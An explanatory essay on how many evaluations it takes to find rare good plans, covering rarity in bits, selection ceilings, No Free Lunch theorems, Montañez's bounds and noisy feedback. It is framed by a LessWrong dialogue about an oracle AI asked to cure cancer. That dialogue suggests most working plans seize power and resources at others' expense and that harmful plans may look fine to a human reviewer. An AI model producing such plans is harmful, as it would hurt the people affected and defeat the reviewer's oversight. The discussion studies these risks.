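# The search effort needed to find rare good plans, and how the evaluator's reliability and speed limit it

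## Rare good plans and how rarity is measured in bits

A search for a plan needs a generator, which proposes plans, and an evaluator, which judges whether each one is acceptable. The generator may be a machine that strings steps together at random, a trained AI model or a team of engineers. The evaluator may be an automatic test, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second trained model or a person who reads every plan. How long the search takes depends on how common good plans are among the generator's proposals and on the evaluator's speed and error rate.

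The plan space is the set of all plans the generator could propose. The base distribution gives the probability of each plan before anyone selects among them, and few generators propose every plan equally often. The acceptable fraction, f, is the probability that a single draw from the base distribution is a good plan.

The question of how much a small f matters took its present form in a dialogue on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Consequentialism* index dates the dialogue to 20 January 2022. In it, the writer Raemon paraphrased a conversation with John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). They imagine a user asking an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. A cautious user might offer to read each plan and throw out the dangerous ones. Raemon replies that the user may fail to recognize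 a dangerous plan, and that even a very careful reader will have to get through a great many plans before reaching a good one. Wentworth agrees, saying that the plan space is exponentially large, whereas people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. He adds that most plans fail, and that most of those that work involve gaining power and resources at other people's expense. He thinks the difficulty comes from the search itself, whatever system carries it out.

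One commenter did not see why it should matter whether good plans make up 1% of the total or 0.00000001%, since anyone who can tell good plans from bad can combine that ability with an optimizer, a procedure that keeps moving toward whatever scores well. The commenter pointed out that the two fractions come to about 7 and 33 bits, "not a clear qualitative difference", and that a search that could reach 50 bits would be unlikely to meet a fundamental obstacle soon after. Another commenter objected that judging one plan might take ten hours of thought. Both have a point, because they disagree less about the arithmetic than about how much effort each bit takes.

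### Rarity in bits

If a fraction f of plans drawn from the base distribution is good, the rarity of good plans is log2(1/f) bits. This is the number of times one must halve the plan space, weighted by the base distribution, to get down to the good plans. If half of all draws are good, the rarity is 1 bit. If one in 100 is good, the rarity is 6.6 bits, since six halvings leave one part in 64 and seven leave one part in 128. The commenter's smaller figure, 0.00000001%, is one in 10 billion, or 33.2 bits.

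| Acceptable fraction | Rarity in bits | Expected draws until the first good plan | Expected time at a million draws per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 100 | a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10^50 | 166.1 | 10^50 | about 3 × 10^36 years |

Measuring rarity in bits can also show how many choices must come out right for a plan to be good. Suppose that a plan consists of many yes-or-no choices, that the generator makes each by a coin toss, and that a plan is good exactly when k particular choices come out right. Then f is 1/2^k and the rarity is k bits. Wentworth uses roughly this reasoning when he says that human values take many bits to specify and that pursuing goals efficiently takes few. On his account, nearly all plans that work pursue the goal competently, but very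 few also happen to respect what people care about.

No one knows how many bits a real problem requires. The commenter who had compared 7 with 33 thought 33 was far too optimistic, and gave an even chance that the true requirement lay between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. A third participant thought good plans might be even rarer than one in 10^50, and pointed to a toy environment in which an agent has 10,000 options at each of 49 steps. That makes 10^196 possible histories, or about 651 bits, in an environment far simpler than a cancer ward. But this figure would equal the rarity of a good plan only if all histories were equally likely and exactly one were good. In most practical problems, many variants of a good plan are also good.

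### What blind search costs

Blind search draws candidates without learning from earlier failures. Let E be the expected number of draws it needs to find a good plan when the evaluator is perfect, meaning it accepts every good plan and rejects every bad one. The search always takes at least one draw. That draw is good with probability f, which ends the search. Otherwise, with probability 1 − f, the searcher has learned nothing and expects to need E more draws. So E = 1 + (1 − f)E, which gives E = 1/f.

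The actual number of draws can differ widely from the expected number. The chance that N draws all fail is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − f)^N. If one plan in 100 is good, a searcher has an even chance of finding one after 69 draws, a 63% chance after 100, and a 95% chance after 299. The proportions are nearly the same for rarer plans, with 1/f draws giving about a 63% chance and three times as many giving about 95%. Keeping a list of failures to avoid testing the same plan twice helps very little. If a finite space holds a single good plan and the generator draws uniformly, the list halves the expected number of draws, which saves one bit.

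The two rarities, about 7 and 33 bits, differ by 26.6 bits. Each bit doubles the expected number of draws, so the rarer case takes 2^26.6, or 100 million, times as many. The gap between 7 and 33 looks small because bits are a logarithmic measure. The commenter who had raised the ten-hour evaluation also gave an example in money. If an answer costs $1 to compute and one in a billion is right, repeated sampling will eventually produce a right answer, but it will cost about a billion dollars. In most such situations, the commenter did not expect any method to bring the cost anywhere near $1.

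The number of bits is the right measure of effort for a search in which each yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities. Such a search takes 7 questions to single out one item among 100 and 34 to single out one among 10 billion, about five times as many. A blind searcher learns much less from each question, because the answer is almost always no and a predictable answer carries almost no information. Each draw yields on average about 0.08 bits when one plan in 100 is good, and about 3.5 billionths of a bit when one in 10 billion is.

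The claim that 7 and 33 bits are much alike holds when evaluations steadily supply information to the search, but not when the search is blind. Its defender clearly meant an informed search, since the proposal was to train a model to imitate the human judge and then improve the generator against that model. The estimate of 1,000 bits or more also makes sense only for an informed search, because a blind one would need about 10^301 draws at 1,000 bits. Whether the claim holds for a particular problem therefore depends on whether failures provide usable information, which can't be determined from the number of bits alone.

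### Several requirements at once

A plan usually has to meet more than one condition. If the conditions are independent, meaning that meeting one doesn't change a plan's chance of meeting another, their probabilities multiply and their bits add. For example, if one plan in 1,000 fits the budget (about 10 bits) and one in 1,000 is legal (about 10 more), then one in a million meets both conditions (about 20 bits).

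Wentworth applied this calculation to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Selecting someone with above-median skill in mathematics takes one bit. Requiring above-median writing as well would take two bits if the skills were unrelated, but they are somewhat correlated, so more than one person in four meets both requirements. If, say, 60% of people above the median in mathematics are also above the median in writing, then 30% of everyone meets both requirements, and selecting one of them takes 1.7 bits.

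The rarity of plans that meet two conditions, in bits, is the bits for the first condition plus the bits for the second among plans that already meet the first. This total can be higher or lower than it would be if the conditions were independent. If the conditions conflict, so that only one in ten of the plans that meet the first also meets the second, the second adds 3.3 bits even if half of all plans meet it.

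The dialogue about the oracle involves a conflict of this kind, because a cure for cancer must work and also be safe for everyone else. Suppose that one plan in a million works. If half of all plans were harmless and effectiveness were unrelated to harm, safety would add one bit, for a total of 20.9. If only one in 1,000 of the working plans is harmless, as Wentworth's picture of plans that succeed by grabbing power might suggest, safety adds 10 bits and the search takes 500 times as long as in the first case. One participant in the discussion defended this picture by arguing that people have already found many of the easy improvements in the respects they care about, so the most effective remaining plans tend to have bad side effects in respects that nobody told the optimizer to consider. This is plausible for ambitious plans, but neither the dialogue nor the comment gives an estimate of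 the fraction of working plans that are harmless, and safety could add one bit or several hundred.

### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The same logarithm appears in a more general measure, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to quantify how strongly an agent steers events toward what it prefers. The measure uses the probability that, without any optimization, the outcome would rank at least as high in the agent's preferences as the one the agent achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong review of several such proposals, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. That outcome is in the top quarter, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimization power.

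Rarity in bits is this measure with a threshold that the searcher chooses in advance, whereas Yudkowsky sets the threshold at whatever the agent attained. It measures how improbable it is that a random draw meets the threshold. Yudkowsky also allowed for applying the idea to plans, by asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is compared with the space of all plans. Utility is a numerical score for how desirable an outcome is. He did not expect anyone to calculate the measure exactly for most real problems, and offered it as a standard for understanding practical methods.

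One objection is that the measure records how rare an outcome is but not how much better it is. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post on the same forum, imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and remarks that such an AI is nothing to fear. A commenter on the post gave an example in which solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit of selection reaches 0.99, and 100 further bits can add at most 0.01. The effect is less extreme when plan quality follows a normal distribution. The top one in 100 plans then starts 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the top one in 10 billion starts at 6.4, so multiplying the search by 100 million adds about four standard deviations, a gain whose value depends on the problem.

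Attempts to include the size of the improvement in the formula have not gone well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried counting the share of expected utility, above that of the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But one can then make the score as low as one likes by adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability. Wentworth's proposal gives a score that doubles when the utilities are doubled, although the scale of utilities is arbitrary. The review ends without a satisfactory measure. This matters less than it may seem for estimating the length of a search, because the searcher has already decided how good is good enough by drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable plans. But without such a measure, someone who raises the line cannot assume that more bits mean a much better plan.

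Critics also complain that the measure leaves out effort. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two tasks. In one, the solver gets two numbers and must find a third that, added to the first, gives the second. In the other, the solver gets a logical formula and must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. If a random guess has the same chance of success on both, say one in 10 billion, both have a rarity of 33.2 bits. Subtraction solves the first task at once, but no known method for the second is fast on all large formulas. The rarity correctly predicts how many guesses blind search would need on either task, but it doesn't show whether the problem has a structure that a cleverer method could use.

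### How a better generator lowers rarity

The dependence on a base distribution has drawn the most persistent criticism. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same outcome scores differently depending on what is assumed to be likely by default. The participant argued that choosing this default is the whole problem, because it already determines what makes some tasks harder than others. A commenter on the 2022 dialogue made the related point that "most plans" has no meaning in an infinite plan space until somebody chooses how to weight the plans.

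This is a serious criticism of a general theory of optimization. It is less of a problem for a searcher with an actual generator, because the base distribution is whatever that generator produces, and the searcher can draw a few thousand plans and count the good ones. Counting works only when good plans are fairly common. A searcher who judges N plans and finds none good can say with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/N. Showing by sampling that good plans are rarer than one in 10 billion would require judging about 30 billion plans, so the participants in the dispute had to rely on intuition about f.

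Rarity therefore depends on both the problem and the generator. Suppose a plan space contains a trillion plans, 100 of which are good. A generator that draws uniformly from the whole space finds a good plan with probability one in 10 billion, which is a rarity of 33.2 bits. Now suppose that all 100 good plans belong to a recognizable family of a million plans, such as those that obey the known chemistry of the drugs involved. A second generator that draws uniformly from this family succeeds one time in 10,000. The rarity falls to 13.3 bits and the expected number of draws falls from 10 billion to 10,000, although the good plans and the standard for accepting them haven't changed.

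The family can also be badly chosen. If it contains only one of the 100 good plans, the rarity rises to 19.9 bits. If it contains none, no number of draws will succeed. Raemon worried that an oracle trained to produce reasonable-seeming plans might give its user harmful plans that look fine. In that case, it is unclear whether the training has made the search easier or harder.

Much of what people call skill is a good base distribution. Yudkowsky noted that a solution that seems obvious to a human may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find, and that the human gives it little credit because it comes to mind without noticeable effort. Programs that play board games benefit in a similar way from how their designers set up the problem. A Go program such as DeepMind's AlphaGo chooses among legal moves, and a few moves can affect the game. If it had to propose the muscle twitches that carry a stone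 to the board, it would search a far larger space with a smaller share of good plans. Someone still has to build a good generator, but may need to do it only once. Yudkowsky wrote that IBM's chess machine Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, however many games it went on to play.

The argument in the dialogue fails for chess. One commenter proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same form for each task, but existing chess programs win without any dangerous detour. A search can therefore succeed even when the plan space is vast and contains few good plans. To judge whether a search is hopeless, one also needs to know what generators people can build for that task, and a generator that works well for one task may be useless for another. Theorems about average search performance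 make this limit precise.

### The ceiling on selection

If the generator stays the same, the number of candidates available to test limits how rare a plan selection can find. Wentworth worked out this limit for people in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. Finding one person who meets a requirement of k bits means testing about 2^k candidates. With about 10 billion people in the world, an employer who tested all of them could select for at most about 33.2 bits, which Wentworth gives as roughly 34. The commenter on the oracle dialogue later treated an increase from 7 bits to 34 as unremarkable.

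A few demanding requirements can use up most of the allowance. In Wentworth's example, he wants to engineer a manticore, a mythical beast, and needs a one-in-a-million expert in developmental biology and related fields, which takes 20 bits. Requiring that person to also be in the top 1/32 of the population at writing takes 5 more. If all the skills are independent, about 8 bits remain, enough to require above-median ability in eight other things, with roughly a 30% chance that no such person exists. Wentworth grants that skills correlate and that a project can often manage with somebody who has most of them, which allows slightly more requirements, but he does not think this changes the exponential growth.

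Each additional skill required multiplies the number of candidates to test, but only adds to the time needed for training. Suppose ten independent skills are required, and one person in eight has each. Finding someone who already has all ten means testing about a billion people, while teaching all ten to one person takes ten courses. This assumes that someone knows how to teach the skills, and Wentworth thinks that for the most part nobody does. He says schools and companies mostly select, and suggests this is because a training program needs a test to show whether it is working. Anyone with such a test can use it to pick people who already have the skill, which is probably easier as long as the requirement is only a few bits. He presents this as a theory and gives no data for it.

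Unlike people, plans have no fixed population, since a generator can keep producing more. The limit is instead how many plans a searcher can judge. Someone who judges N plans can expect to find one with a rarity of about log2 N bits, so a million judgments reach about 20 bits, and ten times as many add only 3.3. Improving the generator is comparable to training people. It can get past this limit only to the extent that someone knows how to build the missing qualities into the plans, and it also requires some test of whether the plans are getting better.

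A later reviewer of Wentworth's post suggested combining the two methods by selecting for the one quality that is hard to find or teach and training the rest. If a job calls for 30 bits, of which 20 are teachable, an employer would test about 1,000 people instead of a billion before teaching the rest. Similarly, a plan search could use a generator that already gets right whatever its builders know how to specify, so that the evaluator only has to select for the remainder.

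## Why no search method does well on every problem

If every conceivable problem counts equally, a search method that beats blind search on some problems must do worse than blind search on others. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this for a broad class of methods in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. No general-purpose optimizer, such as a program that imitates natural selection, can therefore be the best choice for every problem. How much this matters for a real problem depends on whether it makes sense to count every problem equally.

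### The theorem and its conditions

In Wolpert and Macready's framework, a problem is a function f that gives each plan in a finite plan space X a score from a finite set Y. With |X| plans and |Y| possible scores there are |Y|^|X| different problems, so 100 plans that can each be good or bad already give 2^100, or about 10^30. A search method, a, is a rule for choosing the next plan to evaluate, given the plans evaluated so far and their scores. It may use chance, but it never picks the same plan twice. After m evaluations the searcher has a list of m scores, d. For any two methods a1 and a2,

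Σ_f P(d | f, m, a1) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a2)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces the list d in m evaluations on problem f, and the sum runs over all |Y|^|X| problems. Averaged over every possible problem, all methods are equally likely to produce any given list of scores, so they are also equal on any measure of success that depends only on the list, such as the best score so far. A method that always moves to a better neighbouring plan therefore finds high scores no sooner, on average, than one that always moves to a worse neighbour.

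Olle Häggström (2005) explains in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that averaging over all |Y|^|X| problems amounts to picking one at random, which is the same as rolling a fair |Y|-sided die separately for each plan's score. The scores a searcher has already seen therefore carry no information about the scores of plans it hasn't tried.

The theorem compares methods by their number of evaluations and ignores computing time. This suits a search in which each evaluation takes a person ten hours, because computing is then a small part of the effort. The theorem covers only black-box methods, which learn about a problem only by submitting complete plans for scoring. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which uses the scores of partly built solutions. The theorem also doesn't limit someone who solves a subtraction problem by subtracting, because that person works from the problem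 statement rather than from the scores of guesses.

Search methods with the same average performance can still differ. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many. A searcher who mainly wants to avoid a very bad result would prefer the first method. Wolpert and Macready had only preliminary results on when such pairs of methods exist.

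### Why relabelling the plans matters

Thomas English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, gives an example with four plans, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A searcher who checks them in alphabetical order is equally likely to find the good plan on the first, second, third or fourth check, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 checks. Every other order has the same average. So does any rule for changing the order during the search, because every check before the successful one gives the same result.

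Failures do carry information in this example. When A turns out to be bad, the probability that B is good rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probabilities for C and D rise by the same amount, so the searcher still has no reason to check one before another. Failures can guide the search only if they raise the probability of success more for some untested plans than for others.

Now suppose that A is good with probability 1/2 and each of the other three with probability 1/6. A searcher needs 2.5 checks on average in a random order, 2 when checking A first, and 3 when checking A last. Knowing that A is the most likely to be good therefore saves half a check on average, while a searcher who wrongly believes it is the least likely needs half a check more.

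In the original example, swapping the names of any two plans doesn't change the probability of any problem, but when A is favoured, swapping A and B does. English showed that all methods produce the same distribution of scores exactly when relabelling the plans makes no difference to the probabilities, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If it holds, every untested plan has the same prospects given the scores so far, so it doesn't matter which is tested next. If it fails, at least two fixed orders of checking give different probabilities for the list of scores. Counting every problem equally meets the condition, but Wolpert and Macready note that so does taking one fixed set of scores and averaging over all the ways of shuffling them among the plans.

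English called the lemma behind his proof "conservation of information", because evaluating a plan reveals its score without changing how probable that score was beforehand. In a preface he added later, he kept the formal results but withdrew this interpretation. He instead described a search program as having a bias toward certain plans and no knowledge of the problem. A program that checks plan A first does so whether or not A is likely to be good. Its programmer may have had a reason to favour A, or may have been lucky. The correction is useful because success by luck gives no reason to expect success on the next problem.

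A search can be fast even when the theorem applies. English calculates that when every score is equally likely, about 921,000 random evaluations give a 99.99% chance of reaching the top 0.001% of possible scores. No method does better on average. But if exactly one plan in 10 billion is good, and it is equally likely to be any of them, every method needs about 5 billion evaluations on average. The length of the search depends on how rare good plans are, and the theorem rules out shortening it by changing the method alone.

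### How few strategies beat blind search by a wide margin

An average can hide the fact that a method does well on most problems and very badly on a few, so the computer scientist George Montañez asked what share of problems can favour a given method. He measured the advantage by active information. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) defines this as log2(q/p), where p is the probability that a uniform random draw is good and q is the same probability for the method. It is the number of bits by which the method reduces the rarity of good plans. A generator that keeps to chemically sensible drug plans, and so cuts the rarity from 33.2 bits to 13.3, has 19.9 bits of active information. A generator that is less likely than a uniform random draw to produce a good plan has negative active information.

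Montañez (2013), in *Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search*, showed that any given method beats blind search by b bits or more on at most a fraction 2^-b of all problems, if b is at least 2 and the space holds at least 19 plans. This result is weaker than it sounds because the count covers every way of marking plans good or bad, and in most of these about half the plans are good. On those problems, blind search succeeds on about half its draws, so no method can gain much more than one bit. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, removed this weakness by fixing the number of good plans, which can be as small as one, and found the same limit.

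Each query has some probability of landing on each plan. Montañez averages these probabilities over a whole run and calls the resulting distribution the method's strategy. The probabilities add up to 1, so if k plans out of n are good and every set of k is equally likely, any strategy has an average success rate of p = k/n. Because success rates are never negative, a strategy can reach a success rate of q on at most a fraction p/q of the possible sets of good plans. When q is 2^b times p, that fraction is 2^-b.

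Montañez proved the same limit for a fixed problem and a varying strategy. At most a fraction 2^-b of all strategies gain b bits or more. Suppose that one plan in 10 billion is good and a searcher wants one draw in 1,000 to succeed. That is 10 million times the success rate of random draws, a gain of 23.3 bits, and at most one strategy in 10 million achieves it. For example, if the 10 billion plans are sorted into 10 million families of 1,000, a strategy that draws only from the family containing the good plan has the required success rate. Picking that family at random takes 23.3 bits, and picking the plan within it takes just under 10 more, so the total is still 33.2 bits.

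A similar limit applies to a scoring rule that stays the same wherever the good plan is. A method using such a rule distributes its queries the same way every time, so it can raise the success rate per query to 1% for at most 100 possible locations of a single good plan, whether the space holds 1,000 plans or 10 billion.

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) express the trade-off as a conservation law in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*. They define a method's bias toward a set of plans as its average success rate on that set minus p. The biases toward all sets of the same size add up to zero. In the four-plan example, a searcher who picks A half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time has a bias of 1/4 toward A and −1/12 toward each of the others. The paper's title refers to another result, that a search without bias does no better than chance. The conservation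 law is more informative than this result, which follows directly from the definition because zero bias means succeeding at the blind rate.

### How much the feedback can contribute

These limits count every pairing of good plans with possible feedback, including feedback that misleads the searcher. In practice people choose an evaluator because its judgements have something to do with which plans are good. For this case Montañez proved a different bound:

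q ≤ [I(T; F) + D(P_T ‖ U_T) + 1] / I_Ω

Here q is the average success rate per query, T is the set of good plans, and F is the outside information the method can consult, such as an evaluator's scores or a collection of training examples. I(T; F) is the mutual information between T and F, the number of bits by which F reduces uncertainty about T. D(P_T ‖ U_T) measures how predictable the good plans are before the search begins, and is zero if every possible set is equally likely. The 1 allows for luck. I_Ω is the rarity of good plans, in bits, when plans are drawn uniformly at random.

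Suppose that one plan in 10 billion is good, a rarity of 33.2 bits, and that nothing is known about it beforehand. If the feedback carries 5 bits about the plan's location, the success rate of a single query is at most (5 + 0 + 1)/33.2, or 18%. This limit may seem high for 5 bits, and whether a searcher can get near it depends on the form of the feedback.

| Information in the feedback | Montañez's upper limit | If the feedback sometimes names the good plan and otherwise gives nothing | If the feedback always narrows the field equally |
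|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 18% | 15% | 1 in 310 million |
| 10 bits | 33% | 30% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 20 bits | 63% | 60% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 30 bits | 93% | 90% | 1 in 9.3 |

Suppose one informant names the good plan 15% of the time and otherwise stays silent, while another always reports which 1/32 of the plan space contains it. Both supply 5 bits on average. A single query to the first finds the plan 15% of the time. A single query to the second almost never does, but it always makes the rest of the search 32 times shorter. The bound limits what a searcher can achieve with a given amount of information, and a searcher with a particular kind of feedback may fall far short of it.

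Montañez applies the bound to machine learning, treating it as a search for an acceptable way to classify things. In his example, a program must label 100 items yes or no, which it can do in 2^100 ways, and a labelling is acceptable if at least 90 of the labels are right. He puts the rarity of acceptable labellings at 59 bits, though the sum in the example comes to about 56. If the training examples carry 27 bits of information about which labellings are acceptable, the program has at most a 50% chance of producing one. This limit applies to any learning software, though more informative examples can raise it.

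### Searching for a search

Since good strategies are rare, a searcher might try to find one before looking for a plan. Dembski and Marks worked out how hard this is. A strategy counts as good enough if it draws the good plan with probability at least q, and they assume that the searcher picks strategies at random, with every probability distribution over the plan space equally likely. If one plan out of K is good, the chance of picking a good enough strategy is

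(1 − q)^(K − 1)

With 16 plans and q = 1/2, the chance of finding a strategy that succeeds half the time is 1/2^15. Finding that strategy therefore takes 15 bits, whereas finding the plan directly takes 4. With 10 billion plans and q = 1/1,000, finding the strategy takes about 14 million bits, compared with 33.2 for the plan. When q is small, the difficulty of finding a strategy grows in proportion to q/p, and therefore exponentially with the active information the searcher wants.

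The enormous figure comes from how the strategies are weighted. A distribution picked at random from all those over 10 billion plans gives nearly every plan a tiny probability, and the good plan has essentially no chance of getting the 10 million times the average that a success rate of one in 1,000 requires. If the searcher instead picks at random among the 10 million families described earlier, reaching that rate takes only 23.3 bits. So finding a good method is exponentially harder than finding a good plan when the searcher picks methods at random from all possible distributions, which nobody does, but not in general.

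Dembski and Marks also prove a result that depends less on this weighting. If the random choice of a strategy treats all plans alike, the success rate averaged over strategies is the same as for drawing plans uniformly, so choosing a method blindly gives no advantage on average. Partial information about strategies does carry over to the plans. In one example, the good plan is one square of a four-by-four grid, and the searcher tosses a coin to decide whether to draw from the right-hand column or the bottom three rows. If the plan is in the bottom right corner, which belongs to both regions, the success rate is 1/6, compared with 1/16 for a uniform draw, a gain of 1.4 bits. If it is in the bottom left corner, the success rate is 1/24, a loss of 0.6 bits.

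### The use in arguments for intelligent design

Dembski was a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the view that complex living things show the work of an intelligent agent and could not have arisen by natural processes alone. Marks was an engineer at Baylor University. They used their theorems to argue for this view, and *The Search for a Search* cites a chapter in which they argue that Darwinian evolution cannot create biological information. The formula for finding a strategy is correct regardless of that purpose. Montañez, who had written a paper with them, applies the same measure to machine learning.

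In a 2002 book, Dembski used Wolpert and Macready's theorem to argue against natural selection. In Häggström's reconstruction, Dembski argues that assembling DNA at random would never produce a large animal, and that no search method does better than random search on average. He concludes that natural selection could not have produced a large animal either, unless a designer had fitted the process to the problem.

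Häggström agrees about random assembly, putting the odds against success at 10^1000 to one or worse, but he denies that the theorem applies to evolution. Averaging over all possible problems means assigning each DNA sequence its fitness independently of every other sequence. This would make changing one letter of an animal's genome as drastic as replacing the whole genome with random letters. But animals routinely survive with small mutations, so a sequence close to a viable one has far better prospects than a random sequence. Häggström calls the theorems correct but banal, and sees practically no potential for them to contribute anything interesting to evolutionary biology. The published version of the paper, *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2007), cites an article in which Wolpert himself describes Dembski's treatment of the theorems as "written in jello".

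Häggström was answering the book. The later theorem about strategies rests on a different assumption, but a similar objection applies to it, because no biologist supposes that natural selection was drawn at random from all probability distributions over genomes. Someone sympathetic to Dembski can still reasonably ask why nature is regular enough for gradual improvement to work. The theorems do not settle that question, and nothing in the mathematics requires the information to come from a designer.

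### How much the theorems prove about real plans

Very few collections of problems have the symmetry that makes all methods equal. If each of four plans can be good or bad, there are 16 possible problems, which can form 65,535 non-empty collections. Only 31 of these stay the same under every relabelling of the plans. With five plans, the share drops to about one in 68 million.

Real problems also have short descriptions, unlike typical ones. Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices and is either good or bad. A complete table of the answers has about 10^30 entries, more than any computer could store. Fewer than one such problem in 1,000 can be described by a program more than 10 bits shorter than its table. English remarks in a later note that, unless the space is small, a program for a typical problem could hardly exist physically. Any automatic test that someone can run therefore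 belongs to a tiny, unrepresentative minority of problems, while the average in the theorem is taken almost entirely over the rest.

But a short description doesn't guarantee an easy search. A program that accepts one password and rejects everything else is short, yet its rejections don't help anyone guess the password. If all passwords are equally likely, the search is like the four-plan example with more plans.

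Wolpert and Macready agreed that practitioners never face all problems with equal probability, but argued that knowing this is not enough to make a search method better. The searcher has to know what structure a problem has and choose a method that uses it. In support, they gave versions of the theorem that average over all possible kinds of structure, and showed that all methods again perform equally well on average. As an example of success, they cited the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods that suit the versions of it people care about. They added that a method's progress so far on a problem does not by itself justify expecting more, since that also requires an assumption about how the method and the problem are related.

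This is logically correct, but less discouraging in practice than it sounds, because the required knowledge can be quite general. For example, similar plans tend to have similar results in engineering, medicine and many other fields, so it makes sense to try variations on the best plan so far. Averaging over all kinds of structure gives equal weight to worlds in which similar plans have opposite results, and there is good evidence that ours is not one of them.

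Montañez argues that the usual complaint about unrealistic averages does not apply to his limits, because favourable problems are a small share of all conceivable problems, whatever their probabilities in the real world. But that small share can include nearly all the problems people meet, and Montañez accepts that a method gains on average if the actual distribution leans toward problems that suit it. His results therefore show that a method chosen blindly is unlikely to suit its problem, but they do not show this for methods that people design with the problem in mind.

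In the dispute about AI-generated plans, the theorems therefore support neither side's estimate of how hard it is to cure cancer. Wentworth claims that the difficulty lies in the search itself, whatever system carries it out. This holds for symmetric problems, but the theorems do not establish it for medicine. The commenter proposed combining a good judge with an optimizer, but the optimizer will beat blind search only if the generator already favours good plans or the judge's verdicts on bad plans point toward better ones.

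In the drug example, the chemistry built into the generator supplies 19.9 bits, and the evaluations have to supply the rest. If the evaluator gives only a yes or no and failures reveal nothing about the other plans, the search for those remaining bits is blind. It could be far shorter if the evaluator also showed which failures came closest.

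## How graded feedback replaces exhaustive search

Suppose a plan consists of 33 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) combinations is good. If the evaluator can judge only whether the whole plan is good, blind search needs about that many draws on average. If the evaluator can judge each choice separately, 33 checks are enough, because each check shows how to set one choice. The good plan is equally rare in both cases, so the reduction in search comes entirely from the more detailed feedback.

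An evaluator who cannot say whether a particular choice is right may still be able to tell which of two plans has more right choices. The searcher shows the evaluator a plan and a copy with one choice reversed, keeps the better one and moves on to the next choice. This takes 33 comparisons, one for each choice in the plan. The search is usually shorter if the evaluator can name one mistake in each plan. A random plan has 16.5 mistakes on average, so correcting them one at a time takes an average of 17.5 checks, including a last one to confirm that nothing is wrong.

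| What the evaluator reports | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole plan is good | about 8.6 billion on average |
| Whether a group of 11 choices is entirely right | about 6,100 on average |
| Whether a group of three choices is entirely right | 88 on average |
| Whether a single choice is right | 33 |
| Which of two plans has more right choices | 33 |
| One mistake in the plan, if there is any | 17.5 on average, 34 at most |

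The rows for groups assume that the searcher works on one group at a time, drawing at random until the evaluator accepts it.

The difference comes from how much information each answer provides. If the answer is yes with probability f, its average information, or entropy, is H(f) = −f log2 f − (1 − f) log2(1 − f) bits. This is 1 bit when a question halves the remaining candidates, and about 4 billionths of a bit when f is 2^-33. Over 8.6 billion draws, blind search gathers about 34 bits, almost the same total as the choice-by-choice search gets from 33 answers of one bit each, but roughly 250 million times more slowly.

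*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log2 N bits about what the evaluator wants. A choice between two plans therefore gives at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight gives at most 3. Collecting 33 bits takes at least 33 choices between two plans, or at least 11 choices among eight. This bound doesn't limit how much better the chosen plan is, because one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one.

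### When some answers are wrong

If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, a question that halves the candidates yields 1 − H(p) bits instead of 1, where H is the binary entropy function. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) analyses methods that weight each candidate by how likely it is to be the right one. After each answer, the searcher raises the weights of the candidates that fit it and lowers the others, but never eliminates any. A wrong answer therefore sets the search back, but later answers can make up for it.

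Finding one plan among 2^33 this way takes about 33/(1 − H(p)) questions. If one answer in ten is wrong, H(p) is 0.47, so each answer yields 0.53 bits and the search takes about 62 questions instead of 33. Being confident of the result takes somewhat more. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) quotes a bound for an older method that implies about 81 questions on average are enough to be 99% sure. The number of questions rises steeply as answers approach coin tosses, from 62 to about 400 when one answer in three is wrong and to over 1,100 when four in ten are.

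A search by halving needs an evaluator who can say which half of a list contains the good plan, and few people could do that for plans they have never seen. Dereniowski and colleagues also study a more natural question, in which the searcher proposes one candidate and the reply either confirms it or names a neighbouring candidate closer to the target. If neighbouring plans differ in one choice, a reply that names a neighbour corrects one choice. When one reply in ten is wrong, their bound is about 77 proposals on average for 99% confidence.

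Checking each choice separately is less efficient when answers are unreliable. Gu and Xu calculate how many times a searcher must repeat a question to reach a given confidence. To be 99% confident that all 33 choices are right, a searcher needs about five questions per choice, or 165 in total. Many of these questions concern choices that are already nearly settled, so the answers are predictable and add little information.

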